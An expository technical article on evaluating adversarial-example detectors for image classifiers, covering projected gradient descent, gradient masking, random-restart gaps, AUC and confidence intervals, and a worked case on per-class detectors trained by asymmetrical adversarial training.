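# Gradient masking and failed optimisation in attacks on adversarial-example detectors

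## Detectors, gradient attacks and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) correctly labels a photograph as a dog. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier labels the photograph a cat. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this weakness back to spam filters in 2004 and to neural networks by 2013.

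One defence against adversarial examples leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which is a second model or sometimes only a statistical rule that scores each input and rejects those that look tampered with. Testing a detector requires attacking it, usually with a gradient-based attack that repeatedly computes which small change to the pixels would help most and applies it. If this search fails, the detector looks stronger than it is. A common and easy check is to run the attack once from a fixed starting point, usually the unchanged image, and then many times from random points nearby. The further drop in the detector's measured performance is called the restart gap, and its interpretation depends on why gradient searches fail.

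### The budget and the detector

Suppose the dog photograph comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, on which much of this research runs. It consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, between 0 and 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count a changed photograph $x'$ as an adversarial example of $x$ if the model mislabels it and

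$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two images and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

$D$ is usually a norm. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe the common ones: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a frequent choice, the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels. A value that can move 8 levels up or down has 17 possible settings, so the budget allows about $17^{3072}$ different images. That number has more than 3,700 digits, so trying every image is impossible. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this sort match real attackers poorly, but defend them because they make robustness precise enough to study.

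A detector adds a second test that the attacker must pass. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, give each class its own detector. If the classifier labels a photograph "cat", the cat detector scores it, giving high scores to genuine cats. The system accepts the photograph if the score is at least a threshold $T$ and rejects it otherwise. The attacker with the dog photograph now needs a single change that both turns the label to "cat" and keeps the cat detector's score at or above $T$.

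Some attacks try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together, while others target only the classifier. A detector-unaware attack ignores the detector, whereas an adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), who got past ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, called these adversaries zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge. They also defined a limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the detector's type and training procedure but does not have the trained detector. Resistance to detector-unaware attacks is worth very little; Carlini and colleagues call it "an absolute bare-minimum". Recent detector papers therefore consider stronger attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) bases its final evaluation on attacks that aim at both misclassification and evasion, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a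 detector may withstand fixed attacks on the classifier but fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. Adaptive attacks must be tailored to each defence by hand. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) concludes that this work cannot be automated, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number meant to rise as the attack gets closer to success, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises $L$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its type, takes many smaller steps:

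$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the photograph after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\alpha$ the step size. The function sgn replaces each component of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves anything that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. (The attacker climbs, in spite of the name: raising $L$ is the same as descending on $-L$.)

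For example, a pixel on the dog's ear might have a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient for that value stays positive, the first four steps raise it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, which is over the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. A gradient of 5 and a gradient of 0.00005 produce the same step, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The attack changes all 3,072 values this way at once, and it recomputes the gradient after every step because the best direction may have changed.

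The attacker still has to choose the starting point $x^0$, the number of steps, the step size, and which result to return. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a general version of such attacks in which the attacker keeps the best image from the whole path, which may not be the last one.

Nothing in the update requires $L$ to be a classifier's loss. Against the cat detector of Yin and colleagues, the attacker can maximise the detector's logit $z$, its raw output before any conversion to a probability:

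$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} z(h_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta)).$$

A high logit means "genuine cat", so this search raises the logit to find photographs that the detector accepts. Many detectors instead give high scores to suspicious inputs, and for those the attacker lowers the score. In the evaluation in *USAD* (2026), a paper on a statistical detector, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector together by maximising the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, within an $L_\infty$ budget.

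### Error rates and AUC

A made-up detector with very few photographs is enough to show how the usual measures work. High scores mean "looks natural".

| Photographs | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Five clean ones | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Five after a weak attack | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| The same five after a stronger attack | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.35, the detector rejects one clean photograph in five, a false-positive rate of 20%. It rejects three of the five weakly attacked ones, a true-positive rate (or detection rate) of 60%. These figures follow Carlini and Wagner in treating "adversarial" as the positive finding. Yin and colleagues treat "clean" as positive, so their true-positive rate is the share of clean photographs accepted, here 80%, and their false-positive rate is the share of attacked photographs accepted, here 40% rather than 20%. They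 also count an attacked photograph as a false positive only if it fools the classifier, because many perturbed photographs do not.

In practice a defender sets the threshold on clean data, at a false-alarm rate that users will tolerate; *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) aims for 2%. AUC needs no threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the two rates against each other, and it equals the probability that a random clean photograph scores higher than a random attacked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Five clean and five attacked photographs make 25 pairs. Under the weak attack, the four highest-scoring clean photographs score higher than all five attacked ones, which gives 20 pairs, and the clean photograph at 0.3 scores higher than three attacked ones, which gives three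 more. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92.

Yin and colleagues prefer AUC because they found it more stable than rates at a single threshold. But AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use, so a detector that let two in five attacks through still had a seemingly good AUC of 0.92.

Under the stronger attack, the detector ranks only 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 14 pairs correctly, so the AUC drops to 0.56. At the old threshold it catches none of the adversarial examples. Its false-positive rate is still 20%, because that rate is counted on clean photographs. The detector is the same in both rows, so the drop comes from the attacker's more thorough search.

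Robust accuracy is the natural summary of how a classifier and detector perform together. It is the share of inputs for which the attack fails to make the classifier mislabel the input without the detector rejecting it. A rejected input counts as correct even if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Carlini and colleagues write worst-case loss as

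$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right].$$

The maximum loss is defined over every photograph within the perturbation budget, but a PGD run visits perhaps a few hundred of them. The true maximum is at least as high as the loss PGD reaches, so the true robustness is at most what the attack measured. If a detector has an AUC of 0.92 under some attack, its true worst-case AUC is 0.92 or less.

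If the search finds no adversarial example for the dog photograph, either none exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the failed run looks the same in both cases. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its defender has to show that no attack works. Establishing a lower bound on robustness requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

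A defence's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robustness, and the bound can be very loose. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Optimising the attack on a copy of the model with one awkward component replaced, then applying the results to the original, lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the model's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The sample was only 100 images, but the perturbation budget was the same throughout, so the AutoAttack figure overstates the defence's robustness by at least 50 percentage points.

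### Gradient masking

Zhang and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's many misses to gradient masking. The term comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016). *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* applies it to defences that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients". Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a photograph the label of the most similar image in its training set. A tiny change to the dog photograph almost never changes the label, so the output is flat and the gradient is zero. Some change within the budget may still flip the label, and an attacker can look for one by training a smooth imitation of the model, following the imitation's gradients, and trying the result on the original.

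Papernot and colleagues trained a second model to imitate one that had been trained on examples with small adversarial perturbations. Attacks on the original model succeeded 10.12% of the time when built from its own gradients and 38.54% of the time when built from the imitation. The model's own gradients should have produced the stronger attack, so this result strongly suggests that they were misleading. When the original model was trained with perturbations twice as large, both attacks rarely succeeded, at 0.91% using its own gradients and 1.31% using the imitation.

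Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, pictures a photograph as a dot, the edge of the "dog" region as a line, and the gradient as an arrow from the dot. In an undefended model, the line is close and the arrow points at it. Real robustness moves the line away, whereas masking only turns the arrow. One of Gomes's models, trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255, classified 71.0% of clean images correctly and 88.5% of images under a one-step attack of that size, but 0% under PGD. In such models, the loss rises steeply very close to the photograph and then falls again, so one long step in the gradient's direction overshoots. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems right because *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists gradients that are too small, too noisy or badly aimed, and each of these problems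 can be more or less severe.

In Gomes's example, the masking arose during training. Athalye and colleagues studied masking that follows from a defence's construction, which they called *obfuscated gradients* and classified by cause. They found it in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, and broke six of them completely and one partially.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative, or because of numerical instability. For example, the defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of yes/no answers (is it above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on). Between those cut-offs the gradient is zero. A detector that outputs only "accept" or "reject" has the same problem, which is a good reason to attack its logit instead.

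*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, gives a recent example of gradient masking caused by arithmetic. The trained models were often so confident that their output was exactly [1, 0]. With the common cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the last layer is the predicted probabilities minus the true label, here [1, 0] − [1, 0], so every pixel receives a gradient of zero and PGD makes no progress. With a different loss, the attack could make progress again.

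*Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence randomises the photograph or the network at each use. One pass yields the gradient for one random draw $t$, and the next pass yields another. The remedy is to average over many draws, since

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))].$$

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about $10^{-30}$ of its size, and a factor of 2 multiplies it by about $10^{30}$. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so it can still work with a tiny gradient, but not with one that rounding has turned into zero or noise.

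### Faults in the attack itself

An attack can also fail against a model whose gradients are good. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, list gradient masking, poor settings and too few steps as separate reasons why standard attacks fail. Pintor and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of the loss landscape, which arise from the model and the chosen loss, from failures of the attack's optimisation.

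Poorly chosen settings are a common cause of failed optimisation. Pintor and colleagues cite published evaluations that used 7 and 10 steps of PGD. On the dog photograph, three steps of 2 levels can change a pixel value by at most 6 levels, although the budget allows 8. A step of 16 would move the value from one edge of the budget to the other.

Attacks can also fail because of bugs in their code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries returned the image from the last step even when one from an earlier step had succeeded. Other bugs can make an attack look stronger than it is. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could grow to several times the limit. A figure obtained that way is not a valid upper bound on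 robustness at that limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate script.

A wrong objective is harder to spot. Attacking the classifier alone reveals little about the robustness of a system with a detector, and Carlini and Wagner found that even in attacks on the detector, the obvious loss often made a defence look much more robust than it was. For example, the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic can rise because the classifier becomes more wrong, while the detector still rejects the photograph. A *consistent* loss avoids this problem because higher values always mean a more successful attack.

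It is not always clear whether an attack failed because of the model or because of the attack itself. The ballot classifiers had zero gradients under one loss and usable ones under another, which could be called masking or a badly chosen objective. Pintor and colleagues count a search that gets stuck on a flat region as a failure of the attack, though the flat region is part of the model's surface. A useful test is whether the attacker had to replace or bypass the model's gradients, which indicates masking, or only needed more steps or corrected code, which does not. Random restarts change only the starting point $x^0$, so they can help a search that began in a bad place, but not one whose gradient is zero everywhere or whose loss leaves out the detector.

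## How fixed-start and multiple-restart attacks are compared

The restart gap is the difference in results between two versions of one attack that differ only in their starting points. Both versions use the same detector, perturbation budget, loss, step size and number of steps per run. If the version with restarts also had more steps per run or a better loss, it would be unclear how much of the gap came from the new starting points.

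### The procedure

Suppose a high score means "looks natural", as with the cat detector, so the attacker tries to raise it. The comparison for photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ runs as follows.

1. Choose the budget, loss, number of steps and step size, and set the rejection threshold $T$ on separate clean photographs. Change none of these afterwards.
2. Run PGD once on each photograph $x_i$, starting from $x_i$ itself. Record $s_{i,0}$, the highest detector score of any image along the path.
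3. Run PGD on each photograph from $R$ random points within the budget, and record the highest score from each run as $s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,R}$. Under a budget of 8 levels, a random point comes from moving each of the 3,072 values by its own random amount between −8 and 8, and clipping the result to the range 0 to 255.
4. Compute the fixed-start AUC from the clean scores and the scores $s_{i,0}$.
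5. Take the highest score for each photograph over all its runs, $m_i = \max_{0 \le r \le R} s_{i,r}$, and compute the restart AUC from the same clean scores and the scores $m_i$.
6. Subtract the restart AUC from the fixed-start AUC. The difference is the restart gap.

If a detector gives suspicious images high scores, the attacker keeps the lowest score across the runs. With 100 steps per run, adding 50 restarts raises the number of gradient computations per photograph from 100 to 5,100.

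Papers count restarts differently. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts the run from the unchanged image as the first restart. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "PGD-10×5" to mean ten steps and five restarts, but applies the five restarts to each of two step sizes, which makes ten runs. A paper should therefore state the total number of runs and where each one began.

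### Combining the runs

The table uses the made-up detector from the previous section, which gave the clean photographs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The detector accepts any image that scores at least 0.35.

| Photograph | Fixed start | Random start 1 | Random start 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
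| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Accepted | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The average AUC over these runs is 0.88, and the best single run for the attacker has an AUC of 0.84. Taking the highest score for each photograph across the runs gives an AUC of 0.72. Each run gets two photographs past the detector, but the photographs differ between runs, so together the runs get four past it.

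The worst case per input is the right rule for a security claim. An attacker who knows the detector can score all three versions of photograph C and submit the one that scored 0.75. The average over runs answers another question, namely how well an attacker does with a single attempt. The best single run corresponds to nothing an attacker would do, since it forces one choice of run on all the photographs. (If the detector's output is itself random, the highest of many scores may be partly luck, a problem for a later section.)

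Taking the worst case for each input also gives the lowest AUC that any selection from these runs can produce, because raising any $m_i$ cannot increase the number of pairs in which the clean photograph scores higher. Adding a run therefore lowers the AUC or leaves it unchanged, as long as the earlier runs remain candidates.

That proviso also applies to the fixed start. On photograph A, the fixed start reached 0.5 and the better random start only 0.4. If all the photographs behaved like A and the restart attack left out the fixed start, the restart attack would have the higher AUC and the gap would be negative. This can easily happen when runs are short. A pixel at 120 that needs to reach 128 is four steps of 2 levels away in the unchanged photograph, but a random start may put it at 112, which is eight steps away.

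Huang and colleagues compared PGD with a one-step attack on image encoders (networks that turn a picture into numerical features). They always kept the one-step image as a candidate, so their measure of what PGD adds cannot be negative. But they ran their shorter and longer PGD attacks separately, and note that the difference between those two can be positive or negative.

Studies often use single runs and worst cases for different purposes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) follows one random start per image to study an attack's path, but measures robust accuracy using the worst case per image over three restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) first averages attack success over runs, then repeats the attack with three random starts per input. The success rates rose, as expected,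 and the newer type of network remained more vulnerable at small budgets. The averages were good enough to compare the networks but understated how vulnerable each one was.

### The chance that a start succeeds

At a set threshold, the results depend on how the chance of success varies between photographs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one random start produces a version of photograph $i$ that the detector accepts. If the starts are independent, all $R$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^R$. The expected evasion rate, the share of photographs with at least one success, is

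$$E(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^R\right].$$

(This counts only the random starts. Photographs that the fixed start already gets past the detector count as successes whatever their $p_i$.)

Suppose two detectors both let through 2% of photographs after one random start. For the first detector, every photograph has $p = 0.02$. For the second, 2% of the photographs have $p = 1$ and the rest have $p = 0$.

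| Random starts | Every photograph has p = 0.02 | 2% have p = 1, the rest p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A single run is not enough to distinguish these detectors, but a second run nearly is. If the attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on every photograph, its second run will succeed mostly on new photographs, whereas if it always succeeds on some photographs and always fails on the rest, it will succeed on the same ones both times.

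Real detectors can fall anywhere between these extremes. The function $1-(1-p)^R$ flattens out as $p$ grows, so for a given average $\bar p$ the evasion rate is highest when all the photographs have the same chance:

$$\bar p \;\le\; E(R) \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^R.$$

A reported success rate of 2% for one random start is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 64% after 50.

An evaluator who has saved the result of every run can draw the whole curve without further attacks. If $k$ of the $R$ runs on a photograph succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $r$ runs contains at least one success is

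$$1-\binom{R-k}{r}\bigg/\binom{R}{r},$$

and the average over photographs estimates $E(r)$. With one success in 50 runs, for example, a selection of ten has a 20% chance of including it. This requires the attack to continue after its first success, which many programs avoid to save time.

Croce and Hein's results on plain classifiers include both steep and flat curves. They ran PGD with 1, 10 and 100 restarts, with 150 steps each time, and compared it with their own attack, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. The table gives the robust accuracy of two classifiers trained on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10.

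| Classifier and budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 | PGD, 100 | FAB, 1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_2$ budget of 3 | 59.8% | 29.6% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_1$ budget of 20 | 32.9% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 3.8% |

On MNIST, an attack with one start succeeded on about 40% of the images. If every image had a 40% chance of being broken at each start, ten starts would have left a robust accuracy of 0.6% instead of 29.6%, so some images were clearly much harder to break than others. On CIFAR-10 under the $L_1$ budget (which limits the total size of the changes), 99 more PGD starts lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A single run of FAB then broke nearly all the images that PGD had failed to break.

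Flat curves like these are weak evidence that a model does not obfuscate its gradients, though they are often used as such. *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on a training method for robust classifiers, reports that more PGD steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly, and concludes that the attack was near its full strength and that the model did not obfuscate its gradients. This result supports the conclusion about the attack, if "full strength" means the most that PGD can achieve with this loss. It does little to support the conclusion about the gradients, because PGD's curve was just as flat on the CIFAR-10 classifier under the $L_1$ budget, where PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 29% of the images. *MemLoss* also used AutoAttack, which provides better evidence because it includes other kinds of attack.

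### What failed restarts leave open

When every start on a photograph fails, $p$ may be zero or merely small. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $R$ failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^R = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}.$$

Ten failed restarts on a photograph give an upper limit of about 26% on the share of starts that would work, and 50 failed restarts lower that limit to about 6%. So after ten failures, it would be unsurprising if one start in five worked on that photograph.

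An attacker with enough computing power can succeed even when each start has a very small chance of success. If that chance is $p = 0.0001$ for a photograph, the attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding within 50 starts, so an evaluator who stops at 50 will almost certainly record the photograph as safe. The chance rises to 63% within 10,000 starts and reaches 95% at about 30,000.

Pooling the failures across photographs has limited value. Suppose that 1,000 photographs all survive 50 starts each. The 50,000 failures together put an upper limit of about 0.006% on the average $p$, but one photograph could still have a $p$ near 6% if the others had a $p$ of zero. If instead every photograph had a $p$ of 0.006%, an attacker with 10,000 starts per photograph would get 45% of them past the detector, so an evaluation with no successes in 50,000 runs doesn't rule out this failure rate.

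All these limits apply to one attack with one set of settings. Here $p$ is the share of starting points from which that attack succeeds, and it may be exactly zero even for a photograph with many adversarial examples nearby.

### AUC and low false-positive rates

A large change in the evasion rate can leave the AUC almost unchanged. For example, a detector might score every attacked photograph lower than any clean one, giving an AUC of 1. The defender sets the threshold to reject the lowest-scoring 1% of clean photographs (a false-positive rate of 1%, with "adversarial" as the positive class). If restarts raise every attacked score to just above the lowest 2% of clean scores, the AUC falls only to 0.98, because each attacked photograph still scores lower than 98% of the clean ones. But every attacked score is now above the threshold, so the detection rate drops from 100% to zero.

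An evaluation should report both the AUC and the detection rate at one or more low false-positive rates. The threshold has to stay the same for the fixed-start and multiple-restart attacks. If the evaluator picks a new threshold after seeing the restart results, the detector benefits from information a defender would not have.

When the AUC is close to 1, the change in 1 − AUC is also worth reporting. This is the share of pairs, each with one clean and one attacked photograph, that the detector ranks wrongly. A small drop in AUC from 0.999 to 0.995 means that this share has risen fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. The ratio can also exaggerate the change, because a few photographs can have a large effect on it. With 1,000 attacked photographs, each one that scores higher than every clean photograph contributes 0.1%, so the fivefold rise could come from four photographs. Both the difference and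 the ratio belong in the results, together with the number of photographs.

### A confidence interval for the gap

Both attacks use the same photographs, so the confidence interval for the difference in their success rates should account for the pairing. Suppose the fixed-start attack gets 300 of 1,000 photographs past the detector and the attack with restarts gets 320. Treating the two percentages as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +6 points for the 2-point gap, so the gap could be chance. But the restart attack also tries the fixed start, so its successes include all 300 of the earlier ones. The gap is the 20 photographs that only the random starts got through. An exact 95% binomial interval for 20 out of 1,000 is about 1.2% to 3.1%, which excludes zero.

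For the AUC, the standard tool is a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw $n$ photographs at random from the original $n$, with replacement. Take with each one its clean score, its fixed-start score and its highest score over all runs.
2. Compute the fixed-start AUC and the restart AUC on this new sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

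If the clean and attacked scores come from different photographs, the evaluator resamples the two groups separately but keeps each photograph's two attacked scores together. Huang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare two ways of fine-tuning an encoder. Both versions lost robustness when PGD increased from 10 to 200 steps, but one lost 3.7 percentage points less than the other, with an interval of 1.6 to 5.9 points.

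The bootstrap fails when no image's outcome changes, because every resample then gives a gap of zero and the interval has no width. The binomial limit still works for an evasion rate. In one group of 478 images that had survived 200 steps of PGD, Huang and colleagues found none that failed at 500 steps and reported an interval from 0% to 0.77%.

Resampling photographs also leaves out the variation that comes from random starting points. An evaluator can measure this variation by splitting the runs into separate batches. Fifty random starts make five batches of ten, and the spread of the five resulting gaps shows how much a ten-restart gap depends on which starts were drawn. Neither kind of interval accounts for regions of the perturbation budget that none of the starts led to.

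### Restarts or more steps

A fixed amount of computation can be divided into many short runs or a few long ones. The best split depends on how quickly the chance of success grows with the length of a run. Suppose an evaluator can run 1,000 steps per photograph, and a ten-step run succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$. At least one of a hundred independent ten-step runs then succeeds 63% of the time. Ten runs of 100 steps do better if each has $p = 0.2$, which raises the figure to 89%, but worse if each has only $p = 0.05$, which lowers it to 40%.

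*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to tell when further steps are useless. With a fixed step size and no randomness, PGD's next image depends only on the current one. The red value on the dog's ear might move from 126 up to 128, where the gradient reverses and sends it back to 126. If all 3,072 values return together to an earlier combination, the attack will repeat the same sequence forever. The program can compare each image with a record of the earlier ones and stop at the first repeat. The result, including a detector's AUC, is exactly what the full run would have given, because the program has already computed every score in the loop.

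Doldo and colleagues tested stopping PGD when it begins to loop, using twelve robust classifiers from a public collection and a limit of 1,000 steps. On every model, half of the successful attacks took three steps or fewer. On the images that survived, PGD often began to loop early, after a median of 33 to 88 steps on eight of the models. Stopping at the first repeat cut computation by over 95% on some models, but by under 2% on two where PGD rarely looped.

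They then used the saved steps for restarts. On seven CIFAR classifiers, they gave PGD a total of 500 steps per image and sent it to a new random point whenever it looped. Four of the models looped quickly, after an average of about 35 to 44 steps on surviving images, which left room for roughly 11 to 14 starts per image. On these models the restarts lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 percentage points. A fifth model, which looped later, lost 0.10 points. On the remaining two, robust accuracy rose by 0.01 and 0.03 points, or one and three images out of 10,000. Those two hardly ever looped, so they had almost no restarts and reveal nothing about their value. (The small rises should not occur at all if the restart attack contains the fixed-start run, so the first starts or the arithmetic probably differed slightly.)

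Doldo and colleagues conclude that restarts bring only marginal improvements. That is fair for the models they tested, but those were classifiers whose robustness had already held up in standard tests, and a dozen starts would almost certainly miss an attack that succeeds from only one start in 10,000. For allocating computation, the experiment does support continuing each run until it loops or its score stops rising, and only then restarting from a different point.

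Steps mattered far more in the study by Huang and colleagues, which tested 42 pretrained encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, and kept the number of restarts at five. For the encoder ViT-B/16, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% at 10 steps to 8.4% at 200 steps. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points. The computing time rose from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Anyone who ran five restarts of ten steps on ViT-B/16 and saw little change between them could have mistaken a very fragile model for a fairly robust one.

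Huang and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on the number of restarts. For each image, they measured how much further PGD pushed the classifier towards an error than a single step did, and they ranked the encoders by the median of this quantity, which they call drift. On 20 encoders at ten steps, the rankings from one restart and from five nearly matched, with a Spearman correlation above 0.97 (1 means the same order). One restart was therefore enough to rank the encoders by drift, but the survival rates may still have changed, because extra restarts could lower them all without changing the order. The extra restarts did help with prediction. Across all 42 encoders, drift at five restarts predicted the loss of robustness between 10 and 200 steps with a correlation of 0.81, while drift at one restart predicted nearly the same loss with a correlation of 0.72.

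## A worked case: detectors built by asymmetrical adversarial training

The cat detector in the earlier examples is one of ten detectors in a real system. Yin and colleagues ran a restart test on one of the ten and found almost no restart gap. In 2020 other researchers attacked the whole system with a different loss, and the robust accuracy of one version fell from 30% to 11%. The restart result was correct for the single detector, but the weakness was in the loss that Yin and colleagues used to attack the classifier and detectors together.

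### Training one detector per class

Each detector $d_k$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "a genuine member of class $k$". The cat detector trains on clean cats, for which the right answer is 1, and on images of everything else, for which the right answer is 0. Before the detector sees a dog or a lorry, PGD changes the image to make it look as cat-like as possible to the detector itself. Yin and colleagues write the training problem as

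$$\min_{\theta_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\setminus k}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(d_k(x+\delta),0)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\left[L(d_k(x),1)\right],$$

where $\theta_k$ are the detector's parameters, $D_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$, $D_{\setminus k}$ is the set of all the others, and $L$ is the log loss. If the detector outputs $p$ for an image that should get 0, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$. Suppose that the cat detector gives the unchanged dog photograph 0.1, a loss of 0.11, and that PGD finds a version within the budget that gets 0.6, a loss of 0.92. Training then adjusts the detector to lower its score on that second version, PGD attacks the adjusted detector, and so on.

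The method is asymmetrical because PGD attacks only the images from other classes. A cat detector, for example, doesn't need training on cat images altered to look less like cats, because the worst outcome is that the system rejects an attacked image, which counts as correct. This makes very large perturbation budgets possible. One of the MNIST detectors has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, so an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. A detector only has to give that square a low score, whereas a classifier would have to identify the original digit, which is impossible.

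Yin and colleagues simplified the objective they started from. The system consults the cat detector only when the classifier labels an image "cat", so the attack in training should strictly be limited to changes that produce that label. They dropped this condition because it complicates the search. A maximum over more images cannot be lower, so a detector that keeps the new loss low also keeps the original one low. They then sorted the training images by their true labels instead of the classifier's, because a classifier can fit its training images almost perfectly. The detector therefore trains without any reference to the classifier. In principle the simplified objective is the cautious choice, provided that PGD comes close to the true maximum.

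### Two ways to use the detectors

In the *integrated* system, described in the first section, an ordinary classifier $f$ chooses the label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The classifier has no defence of its own and is 95% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

The *generative* system has no separate classifier. It computes all ten logits $h_1(x),\dots,h_{10}(x)$, predicts the class with the highest one, and rejects the image if even that logit is below $T$. Yin and colleagues justify this by reading each detector as an unnormalised probability model of its class:

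$$p(x\mid k)=\frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{Z_k}.$$

The constant $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would take an integral over every possible image, so the method treats it as the same for all classes. If the classes are also equally common, Bayes' rule gives the class with the highest logit. An error in this assumption can change the labels. If the cat detector's logits were all three points too high, for example, the system would label too many images as cats.

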